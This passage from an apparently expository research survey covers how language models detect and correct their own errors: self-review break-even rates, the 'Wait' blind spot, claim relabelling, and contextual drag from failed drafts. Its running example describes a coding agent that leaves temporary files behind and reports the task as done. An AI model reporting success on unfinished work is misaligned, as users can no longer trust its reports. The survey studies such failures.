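| Adding a direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first method did no better than changing concepts at random. Oddly, its best setting switched the hazard concepts off. At normal strength, the fourth method spoiled as many cases as it corrected, but at five and ten times that strength it corrected more than it spoiled. Even at ten times, its best setting, it failed to correct 60 of the 79 missed hazards. This result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers computed the direction from the same cases they then tried to correct. The table also leaves out any benign cases that the method turned into false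 alarms.

Yang and Jia's push towards retraction had a far larger effect, but it affected right and wrong answers alike. Pushing a model towards a general behaviour such as retraction seems easier than making it use a particular piece of information where relevant.

A probing study of tool use by Cheng and colleagues offers a possible reason. According to the summary in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a probe can read both the model's belief that it needs a tool and its decision to use one, but the directions for the two diverge in the later layers, even though the belief is still present. Basu's team suggests leaving the model's answer unchanged and using the probe separately to flag doubtful cases and send them to a person.

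### Showing a model its own weak points

The missing information might simply need to be in the context, where the model can read it. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested this with 16 models, mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025. He first measured each model's accuracy in eight subject areas and called an area weak if the model scored below its own median there. The models then worked on tasks with parts from different areas, and could answer each part themselves, use a tool or pass it on. Wang counted a *confident failure* when a model answered alone in a weak area and got it wrong:

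confident failure rate = weak-area parts answered alone and wrongly / all weak-area parts

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about weak areas | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program uses the scores to decide who answers | 14.3% |

In the discussion, Wang gives 56.2% for the first condition and describes it as models failing to act on their self-knowledge. But the measure counts wrong answers in areas where an earlier test had found the model weak, and doesn't record what the model believed about itself. Wang also found that the models were generally overconfident, so some of these failures must have come from models that gave no sign of expecting trouble.

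The second condition is a better test of the gap because the relevant facts were in the context but made no difference. Adding an instruction reduced failures by about nine points. Similarly, an agent told that it tends to leave files behind still has to work out what to do about it, while an agent told to delete those files before it reports success does not.

The large drop in confident failures in the last condition is partly due to how they are counted. The program, rather than the model, decided when to hand over a part of the work, and no part it handed over could count as a confident failure. About 39% of these handovers were unnecessary. When Wang assumed that whoever received the work would get only half of it right, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. This gain is useful but much smaller than the fall in confident failures suggests.

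In another experiment, which was closer to an ordinary correction, Wang gave 15 models feedback on their answers in one subject and then had them bet points on further questions. A model that learned from the feedback should bet differently on related questions than on unrelated ones. For most models, the difference was close to zero.

### Failing to infer and failing to act

A bad result alone doesn't show whether a model misread the situation or read it correctly and acted badly. Many tests make this harder to determine by comparing the model with a program that has information hidden from the model, so any shortfall combines the effects of missing information and poor action. Deb and Krishnan built a business simulation to separate the two and ran four recent models on it in July 2026.

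The model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six conditions are hidden from it, including customer demand, the health of a supplier and congestion at the port. Each week it reads noisy indicators, writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order. Deb and Krishnan compare its costs with those of two programs. One follows a simple restocking rule and ignores the indicators. The other reads the same indicators as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden condition and simulates about 200 possible futures before it acts. The model's score is

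skill = (*C*rule − *C*model) / (*C*rule − *C*probability)

where each *C* is a total cost. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the probability program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26, which means that it captured about a quarter of what the indicators were worth.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
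|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The four models noticed problems about equally well, and the two with the worst results noticed them slightly sooner. The models differed in how they responded to the problems. Each model ran only once per scenario, but a difference this large across 50 scenarios is unlikely to be chance.

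Deb and Krishnan also report how often stock ran out in weeks when the model had correctly named a problem. In scenarios with long port congestion, it ran out in 34% to 43% of those weeks. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem than in weeks when they had missed it. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand, and stock may run out because of an order placed weeks earlier, so these percentages don't measure how often models knew of a problem and did nothing.

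In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised in its written explanation that the port was congested. Six weeks later, after two weeks with no stock, it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, although the same congestion was holding them up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered too much when a canal closed for two weeks. It added 80 units to the 117 in transit, with demand at about 20 a week, and went on paying for them after the canal reopened.

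Both models diagnosed the problem correctly, but deciding how much to order when a port is congested also requires a calculation, which neither model did properly. The comparison is also slightly unequal, because the probability program uses the exact odds that govern the simulated world, while the models had only a description. Some of the apparent failure to act was therefore a failure to work out the right action.

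Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of them, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the highest rate, but these cases made up only about 13% of the decisions it failed to get fully right. In the rest, the scoring software found no sign of the correct step in its reasoning.

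Even those percentages may overstate what the models knew, because a model often listed the correct treatment among several permitted ones and then asked for more information. A model that lists every option will include the right one whether or not it knows which one is right. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its readiness to commit to decisions, which were often wrong.

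### A correction the model can restate

If the agent can repeat the clean-up rule word for word, the rule is in its context, so a lost correction is unlikely to explain the files it leaves behind. Like an apology, reciting the rule is weak evidence that the agent will follow it on the next task, because a model can recite the rule just as easily whether or not it will delete its files.

Gemma2 could write the formula but misread its result, and Claude Sonnet 5 could name the congestion but counted the trapped units as available. Both models got the general statement right and the particular case wrong. A user can learn more by asking the agent to apply the rule, for example by asking which files in the folder it covers. If the agent lists the user's own logs or misses a script it wrote an hour ago, the rule needs to be clearer, and another promise from the agent will not help.

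An agent can list the right files and still fail to delete them. Similarly, when a later session loads a saved correction, the agent can have it in context and not obey it, a problem called the access-compliance gap. Training can make the right action more likely, as it did in the bandit games. Without such training, the user can have a program inspect the folder before the agent can finish, so that the result no longer depends on whether the model acts on what it can state.

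## Finding errors without outside help

*Intrinsic self-correction* is a model's attempt to find and fix its own errors with no outside information. Suppose a user has told a coding agent to delete its temporary files, but the agent leaves a file behind again on the next task and is about to report that the task is done. Only the agent can catch the mistake before the user does. It could do so intrinsically by rereading the session and noticing that it created three files and deleted two. It could also list the folder's contents, but the listing would be new information, so it would count as external feedback.

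In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning problems unless they were told which answers were wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) revisits one of their results, in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly at first but only 183 after reviewing its answers. When the researchers had it revise only the wrong answers, it got 195 right. GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes but could not tell which answers were already right.

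Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated finding a mistake from fixing it. They told a model where the mistake in its reasoning was and had it redo the work from that step. On a word-sorting task, accuracy rose by 23.5 points among answers that had been wrong and fell by 11.1 points among answers that had been right despite the mistake. When the location was chosen at random, the gain was only 11.8 points and the loss was 15.6. They concluded that finding the mistake was the main bottleneck. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier study in which prompted models had corrected themselves successfully, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

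Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which often check their work before they answer. Researchers have also found more tasks that suit self-correction.

### The break-even point

A review can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones. If *p* is the accuracy before the review, *f* the chance of fixing a wrong answer and *b* the chance of spoiling a right one, then

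accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The review helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means that

*b* < (1 − *p*)*f* / *p*

A model that gets 90 of 100 tasks right and fixes 20% of its mistakes will correct two of its ten wrong answers. It breaks even if it also spoils two of the 90 right ones, so review helps only if *b* is below about 2.2%. At the same fix rate, the limit would be 20% for a model with 50% accuracy and about 1.1% for one with 95%, so a reviewing habit that helps a weak model can make a strong one less accurate.

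In 2023, GPT-4 spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. It started with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, and ended with eight fewer right. Reitich calculates that it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 of the right answers, or 4.2% to 8.9%. Even if it had fixed all nine mistakes, spoiling more than 4.7% of its right answers would have caused a net loss.

A model can break working code just as easily when it revises its own work. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (7.8%). At that rate, a model that writes correct programs 90% of the time would have to repair about 70% of its faulty ones to offset the damage. When the request also included material from a second model, Llama broke 100 programs, so extra text in the context can make a review worse.

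The widest survey of these rates, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, though Zhang could check the full records for only two of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems after review, fixing 35% of its wrong answers and spoiling 19% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 90% would drop to about 76%.

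Llama's gain may not come from self-correction, because 17.4% is far below the model's usual score on such problems. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that in small and mid-sized open models, fixing an answer's format can be mistaken for self-correction. The scoring software may fail to read a correct answer at first, then accept it when the review restates it in the expected form.

The wording of the request matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same reading-comprehension answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed the models harder to change their answers led them to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Even when Tran simply repeated a question, without hinting at an error, accuracy fell slightly.

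### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models overlook errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. Tsui gave models a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "The answer is 3". In one version, the wrong answer was the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the other, it was part of the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. Tsui did not ask the model to look for mistakes in either version.

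He used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a faulty step, and 448 harder problems with faulty solutions written by an earlier model. The table shows how often, on average, 14 open models reached the right answer when not in a reasoning mode.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
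| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the *blind spot* as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in own reply) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

For school mathematics, the blind spot calculated from the averages is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Across all models and all three sets, it averaged 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors, because they did so when a user appeared to have made them.

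Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, but text that follows "Wait" usually reconsiders what came before, so adding it makes a correction more likely.

Some of the blind spot on the trivial questions arises because models stop after giving the answer. "The answer is 3" is a complete reply, and several models often added nothing to it, which counted as a failure. Yang and Jia's models missed chances to retract an answer in the same way. Adding "Wait" prevents this because a model can hardly end its reply there. But stopping can't explain most of the mathematics results, because in those tests the error came before the final answer and the model still had work to do.

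Every question in the test contained an error, so the test measures only *f* and would not show whether "Wait" also makes a model abandon right answers. At 90% accuracy, raising *f* from 18.3% to 79.6% would raise the break-even limit for *b* from 2.0% to 8.8%, but Zhang's models often exceeded even the higher limit. The tested models also had not made the errors themselves, even in the "own reply" condition, and a model's real mistakes may be harder for it to fix.

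Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 14B, which can run with reasoning on or off, scored an average of 84% with it on and 12% with it off. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the average to 88%. To look for an explanation, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" at the start of sentences in public training data. Only about 5% to 10% of the examples in ordinary instruction sets contained any. In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Training data made up mostly of polished answers therefore includes few examples of writers stopping to correct themselves.

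### The same claim under another label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that the label on a piece of text matters more than whether the model wrote it. They had an agent work through problems, planted a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 in its reasoning on each one, and let it continue. For the problems where it failed to correct the claim, they then asked it to check its reasoning and to name and correct any wrong intermediate result.

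In the control condition, the agent received only that request. In the others, it first received a second, exact copy of the claim as a user message, calculator output, or a system message marked as memory. Another model judged whether the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. Relabelling the claim as the user's made models explicitly flag it significantly more often in ten combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these increases remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the claim in the control condition but flagged it 93% of the time when it came from the user. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. In the two combinations with no significant effect, the models already flagged most of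 the claims without relabelling.

Flagging an error and getting the answer right turned out to be different things. Chen's team checked the final answers of two models on the mathematics problems:

| Model and condition | Flagged the false claim | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, audit request only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, claim repeated as memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, audit request only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
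| Llama 3.3 70B, claim repeated as memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Without any relabelling, Llama reached the right answer 70% of the time by reworking the problem and replacing the bad figure, but it never mentioned the false claim. Repeating the claim as memory made it far more likely to name the error, but its final answers became, if anything, worse. None of the eight comparisons of final answers was statistically significant, and 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that relabelling makes models point out errors, but not that it makes them more accurate. Users who judge a model by what it admits would underrate Llama's work here, and they can overrate a model that apologises.

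In a separate test on problems that Qwen had already solved, its final answer adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. This suggests that the label can affect answers too. The result is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 76.7% in the table, unless the choice of problems or the wording of the request explains the difference.

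In Qwen, at least, much of the increase in flagging came from a word that presents the claim as a record to check. Repeating the claim in a system message tagged "memory" raised flagging from 16.7% to 70.0%. With a meaningless tag, the system message produced only 30.0%, no better than the 33.3% from plain square brackets around the second copy, so the role was not the whole cause. Nor was reading the claim twice, since putting the second copy inside Qwen's reasoning raised flagging by only 6.7 points.

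General warnings helped even less. Qwen flagged one claim in 30 when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and none when told that its arithmetic might be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models could check the claim but had no practised way to single it out from the rest of their reasoning. If so, "check whether 5 × 16 is 96" is a much stronger instruction than "check your work".

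### Errors that resist a second look

Planted errors are convenient to study because the researcher knows where they are. A model's own errors may be different, since they occur on problems it has already got wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three models to check their own wrong solutions to 500 of the more complex school mathematics problems.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Fixed after review | Share fixed |
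|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 45 | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 | 29.1% |

The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the *accuracy-correction paradox*. He suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper". Misreadings of the problem and faulty logic made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, which are easier to spot on a second pass.

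The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more successes, and the confidence intervals of all three models overlap. The models also classified their own errors, though they may not have correctly identified what went wrong. Li never asked them to review correct solutions, so *b* is unknown.

Li also asked each model to locate its mistake, then gave it that location as a hint. The share of errors fixed fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. It rose to 26.7% for DeepSeek, although Li writes in the paper's summary that hints hurt every model. Hints had helped when Tyen's team supplied the true locations, so the likely problem is that Li's models pointed to the wrong step.

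However, models sometimes fail to improve their answers even when they have some ability to detect errors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models a multiple-choice task that asked which line of reasoning led to a given answer to a mathematics problem. On review, the models changed their wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could distinguish them to some extent. Yet no model's accuracy rose by more than half a percentage point, and some models' accuracy fell slightly. Paid human annotators with no special expertise improved from 83% to 88% on the same task.

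To test how well models fix mistakes they know about, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three options would fix a third of its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only 17%. Those two benefited mostly from leaving right answers alone. Tao and colleagues also report that the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 gained little from review.

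Tao and colleagues argue that rereading an answer adds no information about the truth, so it can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer. This would hold for an ideal reasoner, which would already have drawn every conclusion the question allows. But a real model has done only limited computation when it first answers. The answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, follows from the question, so more work can uncover it without any new facts. Whether review helps should then depend on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one.

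### Tasks that suit a second look

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One of their tasks was *satisfiability*, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. A suitable assignment is hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula clause by clause. The other tasks were difficult reasoning puzzles, questions from an expert-level exam, and three word games.

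Their published results show how many answers changed in each direction, which gives *f* and *b*:

| Task and model | Right before | *f* | *b* | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Satisfiability, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
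| Expert exam, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was excellent at reviewing satisfiability problems and poor at reviewing multiple-choice puzzles, so the rates depend on the task as well as the model. On the puzzles, Gemini spoiled 3.5% of its right answers, which was below the 4.8% at which review would have started to lower its score. DeepSeek's improvement on the exam looks more like guessing again than correcting errors, because it abandoned most of the answers it had got right. Its score could still rise because it had so few right answers to begin with.

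Review helped more on the kinds of puzzle that other models had rated as having easier-to-verify answers (a correlation of 0.65) or needing more reasoning (0.54). It helped little or not at all on those rated low on both, such as recommending a film. In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly lower as a result.

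Whether review improves accuracy also depends on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of tests called *CorrectBench* to compare eleven correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and coding questions, with about 100 questions from each source. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, raised accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 91.7%. Reflexion, which is designed to work with outside tools, reached 89.9% with them but lowered accuracy to 67.6% when the researchers took them away.

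The largest gain was on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing. Something other than missing knowledge probably lowered it, and part of the gain may have come from fixing that problem.

Tie and colleagues also tried asking for step-by-step working without any review. This scored 92.0% on school mathematics, slightly better than Self-Refine, but lowered the scores on science and code. Some of the apparent benefit of self-correction therefore comes from extra working, which a model could do before its first answer. This fits their finding that added review brought only small gains in models already trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-V3.

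### Why models miss their own errors

Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of training examples in which writers correct themselves, and Chen's team attributes it to the labels on messages. These explanations are largely compatible. Ordinary training gives a model plenty of practice at answering users' claims but very little at disputing its own, so it would learn to treat the same words differently depending on their label. Chen's team interprets its result in much the same way.

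Training on corrections probably matters more than the labels. In a small check by Chen's team, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged every false claim, including in the control condition. It should not have been able to do this if the chat format itself prevented models from addressing their own reasoning.

Li's idea that the remaining errors are harder also explains why a model can look for a mistake and still not fix it. This difference in difficulty could have a large effect. With "Wait" added, Tsui's models recovered from about 80% of the errors planted in school mathematics problems. Li's models, asked to verify their work, fixed only 17% to 29% of their own errors on problems from the same collection. The models and instructions differed, but a gap this wide suggests that tests with planted errors overstate how well models correct their own.

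For the temporary files, the planted errors are probably the better comparison. The agent can easily delete a file, and it can easily recognise that it hasn't done so once something directs it to look. But it lacks a reason to look at the right moment. The user's earlier correction can supply that reason if it names what to check, such as every file created since the task began, rather than asking the agent to be more careful.

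Asking the agent to explain why it left the files is less useful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of an error can be inconsistent with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

These studies do not measure how often the strongest models of December 2026 fix or spoil their own answers. The newest models with measured rates are from the generation of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. Later models may be much better at finding their errors, but they also make fewer errors to begin with, so even rare false alarms can outweigh the fixes. If a model is right 99% of the time and fixes a fifth of its mistakes, a review raises its accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about one right answer in 500.

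## How an earlier mistake shapes the next attempt

When a model tries again after a correction, its failed answer is usually still in the context. This can lead to *contextual drag*, where a failed attempt makes new answers more likely to have a similar structure. In a related effect, *self-conditioning*, having its own earlier errors in the context raises a model's error rate.

### Why a rejected answer still has an effect

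Suppose an agent blames a date bug on time zones, and the user replies that time zones have nothing to do with it. The context now contains several paragraphs of reasoning about time zones and one sentence rejecting that explanation. The correction makes the agent less likely to blame time zones again, but it has less effect on the agent's other choices, such as which file to examine. The next attempt may repeat those choices without reconsidering them.

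Models learn to stay consistent with earlier text because this helps them predict their training documents, whose parts usually fit together. Later lines of a proof build on earlier ones, for example, and programs reuse the names they define. The same tendency lets a model pick up a format from a few examples or finish a half-written solution, so developers can't remove it without losing these useful abilities.

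### Solving a problem with a failed attempt in view

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a failed attempt lowers a model's chance of solving a problem. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two multiple-choice tests, a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. They tested the three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, only on the mathematics because of the cost.

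For each task, the researchers collected right and wrong solutions from the three open models that did best. They kept only problems with at least two of each, which removed those that were too easy or too hard. Every model then attempted each remaining problem 16 times from scratch and 16 times with a wrong solution, the *draft*, in its prompt. The researchers asked the model to check the draft step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then give a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

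With one wrong draft, the open models' scores on the mathematics typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, or 12 fewer right answers out of 208. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. A second wrong draft often lowered scores further. Qwen3 8B scored 45.7% with no draft, 20.2% with one and 11.1% with two.

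The best models of 2025 were already fairly robust on these problems. GPT-5's score hardly changed on two of the four mathematics sets and fell by about six points on the other two, so the AIME 2025 result is one of its worse ones. Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four points on any set.

GPT-OSS-20B's sharp drop in score seems to come largely from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng's team removed that instruction, the model scored 46.6% on the same problems with the same kind of draft, only about five points below its score from a clean start. Checking makes replies longer, which may be part of the reason. The instruction does not explain the other models' losses. Without it, Qwen3 32B scored 34.1% instead of 31.3%, still far below its 54.8% from a clean start.

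Extra attempts did not make up for a wrong draft. On ten problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3 32B found the right answer at least once in five attempts 98.8% of the time with no draft in the prompt, but 67.5% of the time with a wrong draft.

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, with its previous answer in the context each time. Its accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead solved each problem several times independently and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts. These results fit the finding in *Feedback Friction* that solvers often returned to rejected options.

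### Measuring the resemblance

A lower score could mean that the model imitated the draft or that the extra text distracted it. To tell which, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once.

Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers as leaves and each operation as a branching point that joins two numbers or smaller expressions. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into the other, where each change relabels, inserts or deletes one number or operation.

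Take the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8 as an illustration, and suppose that the failed draft makes 20:

| Expression | Result | Distance from the failed draft |
|---|---|---|
| (8 − 4) × 7 − 8 (the failed draft) | 20 | 0 |
| (8 − 4) × 8 − 7 | 25 | 2 |
| (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 | 24 | 6 |

A model influenced by the draft might swap the 7 and one of the 8s. This changes two leaves and gives 25, which is also wrong. The correct solution has a different structure, with a division that the draft does not contain, so swapping numbers in the draft cannot produce it.

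On average, models wrote answers more similar to the draft when they could see it than when they started from scratch. The prompt had invited models to reuse sound ideas, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed that invitation.

One result suggests that the resemblance is not a by-product of lower accuracy, as it could be if wrong answers to a puzzle tend to look alike. In runs where the model had correctly judged the draft wrong, most models were about as accurate on the puzzle as from a clean start, yet their answers generally still resembled the draft. A model can therefore borrow from a failed attempt and still succeed, but the borrowing does harm when the right answer looks different from that attempt.

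### When the model has been told, or has noticed

In the basic experiment, a model could fail just by accepting the draft as correct. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a version closer to a real user correction, in which the prompt repeatedly called the draft incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer. They also separately analyzed the runs from the basic experiment in which the model had itself judged the draft incorrect. The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems.

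| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled wrong | Wrong draft, model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% | 70.9% |
| Nemotron 7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 56.2% | 83.1% |
| Nemotron 32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 46.9% | 53.7% |

Labeling the failed attempt as wrong helped Qwen3 and Nvidia's two Nemotron models, but none of them got back to its clean score. The label made no real difference to GPT-OSS-20B and, for no obvious reason, made GPT-OSS-120B much worse.

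The multiple-choice tests give a stricter comparison because the label also rules out one option, so a model that uses the label well should beat its clean score. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, five of six models did, by 4 to 13 points. None did on GPQA, so the draft lowered their scores at least as much as the label raised them.

A model's own verdict on the draft was a better sign than the label. In runs where the model had judged the draft wrong, Nemotron 7B beat its clean score on seven of the eight tasks. But GPT-OSS-20B still scored about 23 points below its clean score on three of the four mathematics sets, and Qwen3 32B scored 12 points below its clean score on GPQA.

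These figures overstate how well the models recover from a flawed draft, because a run in which a model finds the flaw is also likely to be one in which it reasons well. Even in these runs, where the model had recognised the mistake in writing without any pressure from a user, it was less likely to solve the problem than if it had never seen the draft. This loss is therefore hard to dismiss, though for GPT-OSS-20B the checking itself may account for some of it.

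### Filtering the draft

If the failed attempt does the damage, one remedy is to clean it up before the model tries again. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revision in its context. In the second, which they call filtering, the model worked in three steps:

1. It wrote a general plan for the problem without seeing the draft.
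2. It read the draft and kept only the steps that were correct and fitted the plan.
3. It solved the problem with only those steps in its context.

The final step did not ask the model to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with a case where the model gets a wrong draft and no instruction to check it.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
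| Qwen3 32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Nemotron 32B, HMMT 2025 mathematics | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 mathematics | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 39.1% |

Filtering was more reliable than revision. It returned Qwen3 32B to its clean score on GPQA and raised Nemotron 32B well above its own clean score on mathematics. Revision often worked less well, probably because the model sees the whole faulty draft while revising, so the draft's mistakes can still influence it. Filtering judges the draft against a plan that the model writes before the draft can influence it.

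But filtering barely helped GPT-OSS-20B on the mathematics, and Qwen3 32B remained more than 30 points below its clean score on general knowledge. Both methods rely on the model's judgement of which steps are sound. Both also at least double the computation, so where filtering only matches the clean score, starting again without the draft would have taken less.

### Training a model to start afresh

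The second remedy changes the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 worked examples, half with a wrong draft and half with a right one. Each example included a correct check of the draft. If the draft was wrong, next came a statement that the problem needed a new solution, and then a solution the model had written from a clean start. If the draft was right, its answer came next.

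| Problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before → after | Right draft, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% |

Training raised the model's scores on all four sets when the draft was wrong, but the only large gain was on AIME 2024, which had just ten problems. It also lowered scores by 22 to 28 points when the draft was right. Before training, a right draft had raised the model's score far above its clean level. Training removed most of that benefit, even though half the examples had taught the model to reuse right drafts.

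Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the draft is wrong. If training gains *g* points with wrong drafts and loses *l* points with right ones, it pays only when the share of wrong drafts, *w*, satisfies

*w* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The threshold is 49% on AIME 2024 and between 81% and 93% on the other three sets. A model that routinely reviews its own work will often start from a right answer, and this training would make its results worse. After a user's correction the draft is usually wrong, so the training is more likely to help there, provided that the user is right.

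The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. This raised scores by two to five points when the model was given a wrong draft. A correct answer received the same reward whether it came from a fresh start or a lucky repair of the draft, which may be why the model learned more from the worked examples.

### Errors in a long series of easy steps

Contextual drag concerns repeated attempts at the same problem. An agent's earlier mistakes could also affect later, unrelated tasks. If the agent left temporary files behind on three tasks, it may be more likely to leave them behind on the fourth because the context shows an agent that does so.

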